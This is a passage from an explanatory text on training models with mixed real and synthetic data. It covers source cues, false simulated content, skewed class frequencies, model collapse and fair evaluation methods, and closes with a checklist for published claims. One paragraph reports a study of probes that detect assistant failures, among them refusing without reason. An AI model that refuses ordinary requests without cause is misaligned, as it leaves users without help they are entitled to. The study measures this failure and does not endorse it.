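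*BugPilot* (2025) tries to narrow this gap by asking a coding agent to add a new feature to a project and keeping the cases where it accidentally breaks existing tests. Like many human bugs, these come from failed attempts at real work. Training on about 1,200 of them gave results around 2% better than training on 3,000 bugs from other datasets. The method finds only bugs that existing tests can detect. For bugs that the tests miss, engineers need natural examples from project histories, or new tests written alongside the planted bug.

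## How a mixture misleads the model

A coding agent that practises on thousands of planted bugs may learn to look for a small change to undo. That habit would raise its training score but not help with a natural bug that needs new code. Mixtures of real and synthetic data can mislead other models in similar ways, often while their training scores are high.

### Source cues

Suppose a factory wants a classifier that recognises faulty parts. It has photographs of 1,000 normal parts and 50 faulty ones, so an engineer renders 950 more faulty parts to even out the numbers. Renderings differ slightly from photographs, for example by having sharper edges and no camera noise, and a neural network can easily detect these differences. A network that labels every rendering faulty and every photograph normal is wrong only for the 50 photographed faults, so its training accuracy is 97.5%. In the factory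 every picture is a photograph, so this network never finds a fault.

Once the classifier follows this rule, it already classifies the rendered faults correctly, so it learns little from them about what a fault looks like. Only the 50 photographed faults still produce a large loss, and the network can reduce that loss by memorising them.

Rendering normal parts as well weakens the cue. With 950 of them, the rule is right for only 66% of the training samples, which is no better than calling every part normal. But half of the rendered parts are now faulty, compared with 4.8% of the photographed ones, so the odds of a fault are still 20 times as high for a rendered part. The cue disappears only if faults are equally common in both sources, which here would take 19,000 rendered normal parts. Counting each photographed fault 20 times avoids the extra rendering, because faults then carry half of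 the weight in each source. However, the classifier sees the same 50 photographs very often and may memorise them, and it learns that faults are far more common than they are.

Assigning sources by region can cause this problem when the regions have different right answers, because the model can then predict the answer from the source. In the lamp dataset, every simulated image shows an approach and every real image shows a press. A policy could learn to press whenever an image looks real, and every image on the real robot looks real. This may be partly why simpler rendering hurt the lamp robot so much, although less realistic images can hurt a policy in other ways too.

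Engineers tend to add synthetic images only to the rare class because real images of the common class are easier to collect. *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026) argues that healthy insulators are so easy to photograph that usually only the rare defects need synthetic images. The paper's classifier only distinguishes two types of defect, but a detector trained this way to separate healthy insulators from damaged ones could rely on whether an image is synthetic. In *Data Safety*, Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026) describe adding generated images to the rare class alone as common practice in areas such as skin lesions.

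#### Classifiers that learned the source

In *Synthetic Simplicity*, Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish heart ultrasound images showing two chambers from those showing four, with 400 of each. In the extreme case, all the two-chamber images were real and all the four-chamber ones came from a diffusion model. The network did well on new images that followed this pattern, but its accuracy was close to zero on real four-chamber images and synthetic two-chamber ones. Guessing would have given 50%, so the network had learned to recognise whether an image was real or synthetic instead of how many chambers it showed.

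The same thing happened with handwritten 2s and 4s, although accuracy fell more gradually as the mixture became more lopsided. Babu and colleagues suspect that a harder task makes a network rely more on the simple cue. Accuracy was steady when about half of each class was synthetic. The extreme case had no real examples of one class, so it shows how strong the cue can be but not how much damage it does in a project that has a few real examples of each class.

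Their test also lets engineers detect the cue by scoring the model separately on all four combinations of class and source. In the factory, a classifier that calls rendered normal parts faulty is using the source, and engineers would miss this if the test set had no rendered normal parts.

Balancing the dataset as a whole does not remove the cue. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, wanted to stop image classifiers from associating objects such as ties with men. They used an image generator to replace the man in a photograph with a synthetic woman, or the reverse, and added these copies to the originals, so men and women appeared equally often in every kind of scene. But the original test photographs showed 2.3 men for every woman. If the training photographs had the same ratio, about 70% of the synthetic people were women.

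To look for a source cue, the team used the generator to repaint one random body part, such as a hand, in each test image. This does not change anyone's gender, so the predictions should have stayed the same. The table shows the ratio of men to women in a standard classifier's predictions.

| Training images | Original test images | Test images with a repainted body part |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 3.5 | 3.0 |
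| Photographs and copies showing the other gender | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Repainted images only | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The classifier trained on the mixture had learned to associate traces of repainting with women. Repainting the people in every training image removed the association and hardly affected how well the classifier recognised objects (66.0 out of 100, against 66.4 with the original photographs). This worked because the generator left the rest of each photograph unchanged. A fully rendered set of factory parts would also contain no cue to which images are real, but a model trained on it would face the full sim-to-real gap.

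Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, proved that adding synthetic images to a skewed dataset always leaves a cue of this kind. Suppose most landbirds in a set of photographs stand on land and most waterbirds on water. An engineer adds synthetic landbirds on water and waterbirds on land until all four groups are the same size. The background alone no longer predicts the type of bird, but the background and the source together do, because a synthetic image with water usually shows a landbird. The real images remain skewed because adding synthetic ones cannot change their proportions. The theorem does not cover weighting or discarding real images, which can change those proportions.

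#### Training on one source at a time

As a remedy, Qraitem and colleagues propose training first on a balanced synthetic set and then fine-tuning on the real data. All the images within a stage come from the same source, so the source can't help the model predict the label. For the factory, the first stage would need rendered normal parts as well as rendered faults.

The experiments measured accuracy on whichever combination of class and background did worst. On a dataset of dogs and birds, averaged over several degrees of skew, it was 30.6% with real data alone, 59.5% after adding images to equalise the groups, and 72.6% with two-stage training. Reversing the stages gave 59.6%. The advantage over mixing shrinks when the mixed training also uses standard methods for protecting small groups. Across three datasets, adding a balanced synthetic set to the real data gave an average of 52.6%,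 and those methods raised this to as much as 69.0% when they treated each combination of background and source as a separate group. Two-stage training reached 70.3% without them, so it is simpler but only slightly more accurate.

Fine-tuning on skewed real data can bring back the original skew. The generator must also be able to produce every group. On a dataset of faces, the worst group scored 82.3% after pretraining on balanced synthetic images, and 69.6% when the synthetic images had the same skew as the real ones.

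*Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) takes another approach, using records of where synthetic data came from to steer which parts of an input affect the model's output. People who build composite samples have these records, but buyers of ready-made data may not. The visible edges around pasted objects are also a cue to origin, within a single image.

Telling the sources apart can also help a model. It helped Lei and colleagues' robot policies, whose real and simulated demonstrations covered the same tasks, so the policies could not infer the right movement from the source.

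#### A weaker case with pet photographs

In practice the rare class usually has a few real examples, which makes it harder to say what went wrong. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, trained a classifier on 37 breeds of cat and dog after cutting eight breeds to 20 or 50 photographs each. They then added 500 generated images to each of those eight. With images from FastGAN, an older type of generator, accuracy on the eight breeds fell from 81.0% to 77.8%, averaged over three runs. With images from a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, accuracy rose to 82.7%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

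For the breeds with 20 photographs, the FastGAN images formed a few tight clusters far from the real ones in the classifier's feature space. Gupta and Brown think the generator produced many near-copies of a few unrealistic animals. Such clusters would also make it easy to tell generated images from real ones, and the study did not test the two explanations separately. Flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of the real photographs also lowered accuracy, to 79.1%, so some of the loss may come from adding 500 similar images of any kind.

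### Wrong content, learned faithfully

A model can fail on real data because the synthetic data are wrong, even when knowing whether a sample is real or simulated doesn't help predict the output. For example, a simulated part may slide into a tight hole when pushed, while a real one would not. Pushing works in every simulated run, so the training loss doesn't reveal the error.

Image generators can misinterpret labels. *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) prompted a generator for a "carpenter's plane", a tool for smoothing wood, and got wooden airplanes. Adding a real photograph from the class to the prompt brought the generated images closer to real ones, but some settings made them very repetitive.

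False content can do more harm than visible flaws. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) added increasing amounts of generator artefacts to real photographs and trained classifiers on them. Any amount lowered accuracy at telling aircraft models apart. But photographs with heavy artefacts that still showed details such as the engine arrangement correctly gave much better results than fully synthetic images. Even photographs with enough artefacts to damage those details did better than synthetic ones, perhaps because they kept the overall composition of the real pictures.

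False content and a source cue can be hard to tell apart, since the model misses real faults in both cases. Testing the model on rendered normal parts helps distinguish them. If it classifies both normal and faulty rendered parts well but still misses real faults, the rendered faults are probably unlike the real ones.

Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, painted artificial defects onto photographs of intact reusable transport containers and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier scored 0.70 on real defects. This score is the chance that it ranks a random defective item above a random intact one, so guessing would score 0.5. Adding 5% of the available real defects to the training data raised the score to 0.81, and adding 10% raised it to 0.88.

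To find the cause, the researchers compared how each kind of defect shifts an image in the classifier's features. For one type of container, the shifts from painted and real defects were 73 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean they had nothing in common. Across the containers, the shifts from two halves of the real defects were only 23 degrees apart. On the textures in a standard benchmark, the angle between painted and real defects was 42 degrees, and painted defects alone gave a score of 0.995. Judging by the benchmark alone, real defects would have seemed unnecessary.

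Wahyudi and colleagues suggest that the painted defects were too different from real ones. The model could also have learned to treat signs of painting as signs of a defect, because every painted image was defective. An engineer could check for this by painting harmless, normal-looking patches onto intact containers.

They also found that the painted defects are better used to teach a model the limits of normal appearance. Three methods that use artificial defects mainly for this purpose scored 0.87 to 0.90 without any real defects. Realism matters less for these methods, apparently because the artificial defects only need to differ from normal items.

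#### Classifiers trained on generated text

Text generators can also express something consistently but differently from people. Alsadhan (2026), in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, had six language models write posts expressing ten emotions and trained a classifier on the posts. It scored 0.77 out of 1 on new generated posts but 0.21 on human ones. A classifier trained on human posts scored 0.77 on human posts and 0.18 on generated ones. Adding the generated posts to its training data lowered its score on human posts from 0.77 to 0.71.

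The generated posts covered every emotion, so a classifier could not infer the label from their source. But the ironic and sarcastic human posts came from separate collections, and a classifier could have learned to recognise the collection. This might explain part of the failure in both directions.

A second test, on personality traits in Arabic, had only 1,335 human texts, and adding generated text raised the score on human text from 0.45 to 0.66. The two tests differ in language and task, but the results fit the averaging formula, in which a biased source helps most when real samples are scarce.

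Synthetic data can also lack content that the model will meet in real use. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect whether an assistant had followed the user's instructions. The training conversations were written by a generator that received only a general description of the task. Even with 590 of these conversations, the probes' average ranking score, the same measure used for the containers, was 0.71 on test conversations built from existing datasets. Probes trained on the same kinds of conversation as the test reached 0.98.

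The test conversations contained six kinds of failure, such as refusing without reason or contradicting a document the user had supplied. Training on one kind helped little with the others, but about 11 generated examples of a kind gave half of the possible gain on it. An engineer should therefore list the kinds of case and generate some of each, although this covers only the kinds that someone thinks of. The list mattered much less for detecting high-stakes situations, because a probe trained on one kind did almost perfectly on the others.

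#### When the average hides the damage

A false region can go unnoticed when the rest of the synthetic data raises average accuracy. If synthetic data raise accuracy by 3 points in 95% of cases and lower it by 40 points in the other 5%, the average still rises by 0.85 points. This is another reason to score each region or class separately on real data. Paxton and colleagues looked at ten classes of generated images separately and found that the classes whose images lay furthest from the real ones in feature space tended to have the worst results. In particular, classifiers trained on the generated images often mistook real frogs for birds or cats.

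Once an engineer knows which region is false, they can correct the simulator there or replace its samples with real ones. A few real samples can be enough. The inspection dataset *ISP-AD* (2025) includes some kinds of defect that could not be synthesised. Adding a few real examples cut the misses in one such group from six to one, though these counts are too small to give a reliable rate.

Lei and colleagues' test with two lookalike simulators suggests that false physics can do more harm once the sources look the same. Engineers should therefore check that the simulated content is accurate before they remove cues to its source.

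### Distorted frequencies

Training on extra examples of rare cases teaches a model that those cases are common. In the factory's first dataset, half of the samples are faulty, compared with 1 in 21 of the photographed parts. Suppose that the engineer has removed the source cue and kept faults at half of the weight. The classifier then estimates

model odds = evidence × training odds,

where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a probability p, and the evidence is how many times more likely the picture is among faulty parts than among normal ones. The correct estimate uses the odds from the factory instead, so

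correct odds = model odds × (real odds / training odds).

Here the training odds are 1 and the real odds are 1/20. If the classifier outputs an 80% chance of a fault, its odds are 4, but the correct odds are 4 × 1/20 = 0.2, which is a probability of about 17%.

The error matters when someone acts on the score. If missing a fault costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the factory should remove a part whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If it applied that threshold to the uncorrected scores, it would remove parts whose true chance of a fault is only 0.5%.

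Oversampling hardly affects the ranking of the parts, because the correction keeps them in the same order, so a ranking score like the one for the containers cannot reveal the problem. The simplest check is to compare the average predicted probability on ordinary real data with the true rate. Grouping the predictions into bands and comparing each band with the actual outcomes gives more detail.

Generators can distort frequencies by default. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) reports that a language model writing claims about passages of text, each labelled true or false, wrote true claims 90% of the time when it wasn't told which label to write for. In the human-written datasets, 33% to 60% of claims were true. A model trained on the generated claims would start from odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "true". If half of the real claims were true, it would report a 90% chance for a claim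 that deserved 50%. Telling the generator which label to write for fixed this, but the paper notes that in practice an engineer may not know the right proportions. In the canola study, unrealistic branch counts similarly turned useful synthetic images into harmful ones.

An engineer can recalibrate the model with the formula above, which needs only the two rates. The formula assumes that oversampling changed how often faults occur but not what they look like, and rendered faults violate this assumption to some extent. An engineer can instead fit a simple curve that converts the model's scores into observed frequencies on real data the model has not seen. This avoids the assumption, but the real faults used to fit the curve can't also be used for training. With 20 real faults, the estimated fault rate alone has a relative error of about 22%.

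A single correction also fails when the oversampling differs between regions. If the engineer oversampled faults tenfold in night pictures but not in daylight ones, only the night scores need correcting.

Models that output an action don't output a probability that can be corrected. A driving model trained on thousands of simulated drivers running red lights may brake at junctions where nobody is coming. The engineer can reduce the number of those scenes, or end the training with real driving at its natural frequencies, but with either option the model may lose some of the skill the simulated scenes were meant to teach.

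### Thinned tails and model collapse

Rare cases can also disappear from synthetic data, and the loss accumulates when models train on the output of earlier models. A case that occurs once in 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of being absent from a random set of 1,000. If the next model learns only from a set without the case, it cannot produce the case, and neither can models trained on its output.

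Common settings for generating text speed up the loss of rare options. Du and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, which raises the probability of each option to the power 1/0.8 and then rescales. An option with a 1% chance, alongside one with a 99% chance, drops to about 0.3%. They also used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely options needed to reach a combined probability of 90%. This removes the 1% option.

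In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new training set, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this degradation "model collapse".

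In that experiment, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that people normally keep old data and add to it. They proved for linear regression that the error then stays below a fixed limit, and they saw the same difference between replacing and adding data in experiments with text, images and molecules.

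Estimating an average shows why. The first model computes the average of n real samples, with an expected squared error of s²/n. It then generates n samples around its own estimate. If the next model uses only those, it inherits the first error and adds another of the same size, so after t generations the error is t · s²/n. If every model instead averages all the data so far, the batch that generation t adds is only 1/t of the total. It shifts the estimate by 1/t of its own random error, and the expected squared error is

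(s²/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds 1.65 · s²/n. The table shows the errors as multiples of s²/n.

| Generation | Replace the old data | Keep the old data and add generated data | Add real data instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

The dispute is largely about which columns to compare. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared keeping the old data with replacing it, and found that keeping it prevents the error from growing without limit. Dohmatob and colleagues found that a dataset with a fixed share of synthetic samples does not keep improving as it grows, whereas real data would. Both results are correct. Even when all the data is kept, the estimate in the third column is worse than the average of the original n real samples. Generated data can be useful in practice mainly when the generator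 adds something the real samples lack, such as knowledge from other training data or a check on its answers.

Increasing a model's size does not necessarily reduce the damage. Du and colleagues' largest model lost proportionally less than their smallest, but Li and Zou showed that in linear regression, mixed training can harm a larger model more. Li and Zou's theory assumes a consistent error in the synthetic answers, and a larger model can probably reproduce more of that error.

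A shortage of rare cases is hard to notice because common cases dominate the average score. Engineers can track the number of distinct words or scene types in each new batch and test each model on rare real cases. Du and colleagues also recommend tracking calibration, which they report worsens two to three generations before accuracy does. But they ran at most three generations, so this early warning needs more testing.

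#### Checking the generated samples

Discarding wrong samples before training can break the cycle. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that selecting the better outputs prevented collapse in a model that computed properties of matrices and in one that summarised news. Du and colleagues contrast their unfiltered examples with STaR, which trains a model on its own worked solutions but keeps only those with the correct answer.

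A checker can be useful without being perfect. Suppose a model solves 24% of a set of maths problems, and a checker accepts 95% of the right solutions and 10% of the wrong ones. About 75% of the accepted solutions are right. A better checker would raise that share further, but a check on the final answer can still accept a solution that reached it by faulty reasoning.

Checking solutions can also reduce the share of hard problems in the training set. A model solves easy problems more often than hard ones, so most accepted solutions are to easy problems, and the hardest problems may disappear. The engineer can limit this by generating more attempts at hard problems and keeping a fixed number of solutions for each level of difficulty. For problems the model never solves, the training set still needs solutions written by people.

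## Testing whether the synthetic data helped

Testing whether synthetic data helped means training the model with and without it and comparing the results on real samples that neither version has seen. A checker can tell whether a generated maths solution is right, but not whether training on thousands of them will improve the model. Synthetic test data can't replace the real samples. In the gravitational-wave challenge, the best network reached 95% of the standard search's distance in simulated noise but only about 70% in real noise.

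### Setting the test data aside first

The engineer should set aside real test samples for every region before fitting a generator, calibrating a simulator or writing a prompt. Otherwise the test samples can influence the synthetic data, and the model then trains indirectly on the test data.

*MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated data on a chemistry task. A tandem mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and weighs them, and a model has to identify the molecule from the resulting spectrum. Real spectra are scarce, so researchers also train on spectra simulated by a neural network that has learned from real ones. Without simulated data, the model ranked the correct molecule first for 9.6% of the test spectra. With simulated data that had no connection to the test set, it did so for 40.3%. The score rose to 43.4% when the simulator had also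 learned from the test spectra, to 43.2% when the simulated data included the test molecules, and to 47.0% with both kinds of leakage. Simulated data without leakage therefore added about 31 points, and leakage added almost 7 more, which is more than the whole gain in many studies of synthetic data.

Removing exact copies of test items from the training data isn't enough. Part of FRIGID, a system that proposes molecular structures, was trained on simulated spectra of molecules chosen for their resemblance to the test molecules. Its reported accuracy fell from 18.3% to 9.1% in a revised evaluation with a different set of simulated spectra. Liu and colleagues found evaluation problems, including coding errors, in at least 18 of the 26 papers that reported results on the benchmark used to test FRIGID in the benchmark's first year.

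All samples derived from the same recording should stay on the same side of the split. AutoScale's calibration scenes, for example, probably closely resemble many scenes in its training pool, because both sets contain re-rendered versions of the same real drives.

For text, engineers can search the generator's source documents for leaked test questions. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) describes searching the texts behind the synthetic speech for runs of 6 to 13 tokens that also appear in a test question. Short runs catch more leaks but also flag harmless stock phrases. Repetition makes a leak worse. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), small language models trained on up to 3,162 copies of a maths test, and their scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. A generator that rewrites one leaked document a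 hundred times might have a similar effect.

Software can enforce some of these rules. *PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for predicting loan defaults. It splits the data into five parts, tests on each part in turn, and fits a new generator each time using only the other four. It also counts synthetic rows that exactly match a test row, after converting both to the same format so that "35.0" matches "35". The exact-match check would miss near-copies like FRIGID's.

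### Which models to compare

The test needs at least three models, one trained on real data, one on synthetic data, and one on the mixture. The synthetic-only model shows how far the simulator is from reality. *A Real-Calibrated Synthetic-First Data Engine* (2026), a study of locating people's joints in images, reports scores of 0.746 with real data, 0.449 with synthetic data and 0.761 with both. The 0.015 gain over real data alone comes from a single training run per model, so it could easily be chance.

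A fourth model should use the same budget for ordinary augmentation. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) trained four kinds of classifier on six image collections, adding pictures from generators trained only on the classifier's own training set. They trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so adding pictures also meant more updates. For comparison, they added the same number of rotated, shifted or recoloured copies of real pictures. These copies alone achieved most of the largest gains. In *Using Synthetic Images to Augment Small Medical Image Datasets* (2025), models trained on brain scans without generated images were among the best, and adding many generated images sometimes lowered the scores.

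Kua and Song gave their generators no outside data so that imported real data could not explain any gain. Earlier studies found that real photographs retrieved from a generator's training data can work as well as the generated pictures or better. An engineer with access to those photographs should also test training on them.

Every model needs the same amount of tuning as well as the same number of updates. Suppose an engineer tries six synthetic weights that make no difference, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of the six will look about 1.3 points better than a single real-only run. The real-only model should therefore get as many tuning runs, for example with different regularisation. The engineer should pick each winner on validation data and then retrain it with new random seeds. A poorly tuned baseline also has more room for improvement.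 On both CIFAR datasets, Kua and Song's most accurate classifier gained the least from generated images.

Repeated runs should vary everything that depends on chance. Kua and Song ran each classifier with three seeds but trained each generator only once, so the spread in their results doesn't include variation from training the generator. Even without that variation, the spread can be large. In *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection*, one classifier trained on a mix of real and synthetic images scored 0.739 with a standard deviation of 0.035 over three seeds.

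Liashkov and colleagues show that testing on a single split can be misleading. They deliberately built two bad generators for a set of 1,000 German loan records. One copied rows with small random changes, and the other drew each column separately, which destroyed the links between columns. Adding their rows lowered the model's ranking score from 0.767 to 0.744, but the score still rose in two of the five splits, so testing on only one of those two would have suggested an improvement. The second generator also scored higher than the first on a widely used quality measure (0.95 against 0.85), so that measure can't replace training a model on the data.

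A result for one model may not hold for another. In *Does Synthetic Data Help?* (2026), a study of five time-series forecasters, synthetic data increased the error in 67% of trials. iTransformer improved in 71% of its trials, but DLinear improved in only 7%. Repeated runs of the same baseline typically differed by 0.4%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Scoring each region

Suppose an engineer adds synthetic data to a car's object detector and gets these invented results on real photographs.

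| Region | Share of real driving | Accuracy, real data only | Accuracy, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 80% | 90% | 92% |
| Dry night | 15% | 80% | 86% |
| Wet night | 5% | 70% | 55% |
| Overall | 100% | 87.5% | 89.3% |

The model trained on the mixture is almost 2 points more accurate overall than the real-only model, but 15 points less accurate on wet nights, which the simulator renders badly. If an error on a wet night is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as one elsewhere, the model trained on the mixture does more harm overall.

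A test set of 1,000 photographs in natural proportions would contain only 50 from wet nights. The measured drop of 15 points would have a standard error of about 10 points, so the engineer might dismiss it as noise. With 400 photographs from wet nights, the standard error would be about 3.4 points. Rare regions therefore need more than their natural share of the test set. The engineer can still calculate the overall score by weighting each region's score by its share of real driving.

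Adding synthetic data can raise a model's overall score while lowering its score on a particular measure. When Ruan and colleagues added 100,000 selected synthetic scenes to the training data of a planner called TransFuser, its overall score on the harder driving test rose from 24.4 to 33.3, but its score on one measure of driving comfort fell from 70.6 to 46.9 on the synthetic part of that test.

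An average can also hide differences within the synthetic data. Niklaus and colleagues tested a published collection of generated text that combines five styles of rewriting. It scored 13.5, slightly below the best real collection, which scored 13.8. When they tested each style separately, using text from their own generator, the scores ranged from 11.8 to 14.6.

### How little a small test set can tell

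For a model with 80% accuracy, 100 test items give a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 1,600 items.

Testing both models on the same items helps, because only the items on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose the real-only model gets 80 of 100 items right and the mixture gets 84. If they disagree on 16 items and the mixture is right on 10 of those, the difference has a standard error of 4 points. Sixteen coin tosses give 10 or more heads about 23% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that the mixture is better. If instead the models disagree on only four items and the mixture is right on all of them, the standard error is 2 points.

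### A test that stops early

Ordinary significance tests fix the number of test items in advance. An engineer who checks the result after each batch and stops at the first success will raise too many false alarms. With five equally spaced checks, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of about 14%. But real test items can be expensive, so it's useful to stop as soon as the answer is clear. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows this.

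1. Train one model on the real data and another on the real and synthetic data together. For each real test item, compute δ, the loss of the real-only model minus the loss of the mixture model. A positive δ means that the mixture model did better on that item.
2. Take a batch of test items and average their δ values.
3. Flip the sign of each δ or leave it alone, at random, and average again. If the synthetic data makes no difference, a δ of +0.3 is as likely as one of −0.3, so the real average should look like any of the flipped ones. If the data helps, the real average should usually be higher.
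4. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the real average will beat the next flipped one. The payoffs make the game fair if the synthetic data is useless.
5. Keep flipping and betting. If the gambler's money reaches 1/α, conclude that the synthetic data is useful.

Here α is the false-alarm rate the engineer accepts. With α = 0.1, the gambler has to reach 10 units. In a fair game, the chance of multiplying one's money by 10 is at most 1 in 10, however long one plays. The engineer can therefore check the result at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above α.

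Suppose the gambler has lost L of the first b − 1 bets in a batch. Winning the next bet multiplies the money by

(1 − η) · (b + 1) / (b − L),

and losing it multiplies the money by η · (b + 1) / (L + 1), where η is 1/28 when α is 0.1. A first win therefore raises 1 unit to 1.93, and 19 wins in a row bring it to just over 10. Losing the first bet leaves only 0.07. Once the money falls to half or less of what the gambler brought to a batch, the gambler takes the rest to a new batch of real test items, which is usually 20% larger. Clear cases therefore use few real test items and unclear ones use more.

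Tao and colleagues compared this with a direct test, in which the gambler bets on each δ in turn. They ran both with α = 0.1 on three tasks.

The first was a simple two-class problem with 100 real and 50 synthetic training samples. The synthetic data truly helped in 573 of 1,000 repetitions. The sign-flip test detected more than half of these after about 500 real test items, while the direct test needed over 1,000 items.

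In the second experiment, a model learned to choose which data packets a wireless network should send first. It trained on 10 episodes from the "real" network and 30 from a digital twin with altered traffic and deadlines. The synthetic data helped in 99 of 200 cases. After 16 test episodes, the sign-flip test had detected 66% of these and the direct test almost none. By the end, the sign-flip test had detected 78% using 88 episodes on average, and the direct test 72% using 144. However, the model trained on the mixture got 480 training updates and the real-only model 120, so some of the benefit may have come from longer training.

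The third task was to predict maps of radio signal strength, using 64 accurate training maps and 192 less accurate ones that were easier to produce. The less accurate maps helped in 123 of 196 settings. The sign-flip test detected 46% of these improvements after 50 test maps, while the direct test detected only 3% (4 of 123) after all 400. The direct test works poorly when a few items have very large differences. Tao and colleagues also scored the maps by how well they outlined the area with a strong signal, which limits how large the differences can be. With this score, the direct test detected 96% of improvements after 40 maps, slightly more than the sign-flip test's 93%.

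False alarms stayed below 10% on all three tasks. But all the "real" data, including the accurate radio maps, was also computed, so the tests remain unproven on physical measurements.

#### What passing the test proves

The sign-flip test's guarantee holds only when the δ values are symmetric around zero. Tao and colleagues assume that useless synthetic data produces this symmetry and that synthetic data never raises the average loss, but a badly simulated region can raise it.

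Suppose the mixture lowers the loss by 0.1 on 90% of items and raises it by 1.2 on the other 10%. The average loss then rises by 0.03. But a batch of 16 items, the starting size in the packet task, has a 19% chance of containing none of the harmed items. When that happens, the gambler wins almost every bet, so harmful data passes the test at least 19% of the time instead of at most 10%. Starting with 200 items would avoid the error here, but if the harm affected only 1% of items, a batch of 200 would still contain none of them 13% of the time.

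Passing the sign-flip test is therefore strong evidence that the synthetic data changed the results, but it doesn't prove that the average loss fell. The direct test can prove that if the engineer knows the largest possible loss, but it often needs more test items. The model can also get worse in one region while its average loss falls, so the engineer should test the critical regions separately. Both tests compare two particular trained models, and training with another random seed could give a different result.

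### When the critical region has no real test data

Without real test data from a region, an engineer can report how the model behaves there in simulation but can't claim that the synthetic data improved real performance. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) argues that synthetic samples encode what the analyst already believes. If so, a simulated test mostly measures whether the model's behavior matches those beliefs. An honest report would give results for the regions with real test data, name the regions without it, and describe any real tests of individual factors in those regions, such as tyre grip on a closed track.

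A few real trials are informative, though they can't show that failures are very rare. If 20 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure.

Simulation can stretch a small number of real trials through a method called prediction-powered inference, which combines a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. It works like the corrected training objective for mobile networks described earlier, but the goal is to measure performance. The engineer runs n test situations both in reality and in simulation, runs another N in simulation only, and computes

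estimate = (1/N) · Σ simulated + (1/n) · Σ (real − simulated).

Suppose a robot's average score is 0.70 in 700 simulated situations. The engineer runs 60 other situations both ways, and the robot averages 0.55 in reality and 0.65 in simulation. The simulator overestimates the score by 0.10, so the estimate of the robot's real average is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60.

The method helps only if the simulator predicts which situations will go well. With many simulated runs, the remaining uncertainty comes from the variance of the difference between real and simulated scores. If the real and simulated scores vary by the same amount, the variance of the difference is lower than the variance of the real scores alone only when their correlation is above 0.5.

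Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried this with a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and now had to handle other objects. They tested 60 objects both on the real robot and in simulation, with five real runs per object (300 in total), and up to 700 more objects in simulation only. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, and the confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.160, which saved over 25% of the real tests. For a second robot policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation gave no benefit. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same approach for delicate robot tasks.

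The guarantee requires the real and simulated situations to be drawn at random from the conditions of interest. No large collection of objects with matching digital models exists, so Badithela and colleagues took their extra simulated objects from an existing library and removed the kinds with no real counterpart. Their intervals are therefore less certain than the mathematics implies.

Prediction-powered inference can't fill in a region with no real trials, because its correction comes from real trials. A correction measured on dry roads may be completely wrong on ice. The method may also help less when the model has trained on the same simulator and learned the simulator's mistakes.

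### A checklist for published claims

1. Are the test data real, and do they include the region that the synthetic data was supposed to improve?
2. Could test items have reached the generator, its prompts or the choice of what to generate? Did the researchers look for near-copies as well as exact ones?
3. Did the generator learn from outside data that the real-only model never saw?
4. Did the real-only model get ordinary augmentation, the same number of updates and as many tuning runs?
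5. Did the synthetic samples add to the real ones or replace them, and what was the synthetic weight?
6. Is the gain larger than the spread between seeds, and did the researchers retrain the generator for each seed?
7. How many real test items are behind each number? If there were 100, a gain of 2 or 3 points means little.
8. Do the results cover each region separately, and did any region get worse?
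9. If the synthetic data has different proportions of each class, did the researchers test for source cues?
10. Did they choose the weight and the saved version of the model without using the test data?
11. Does the abstract match the tables?
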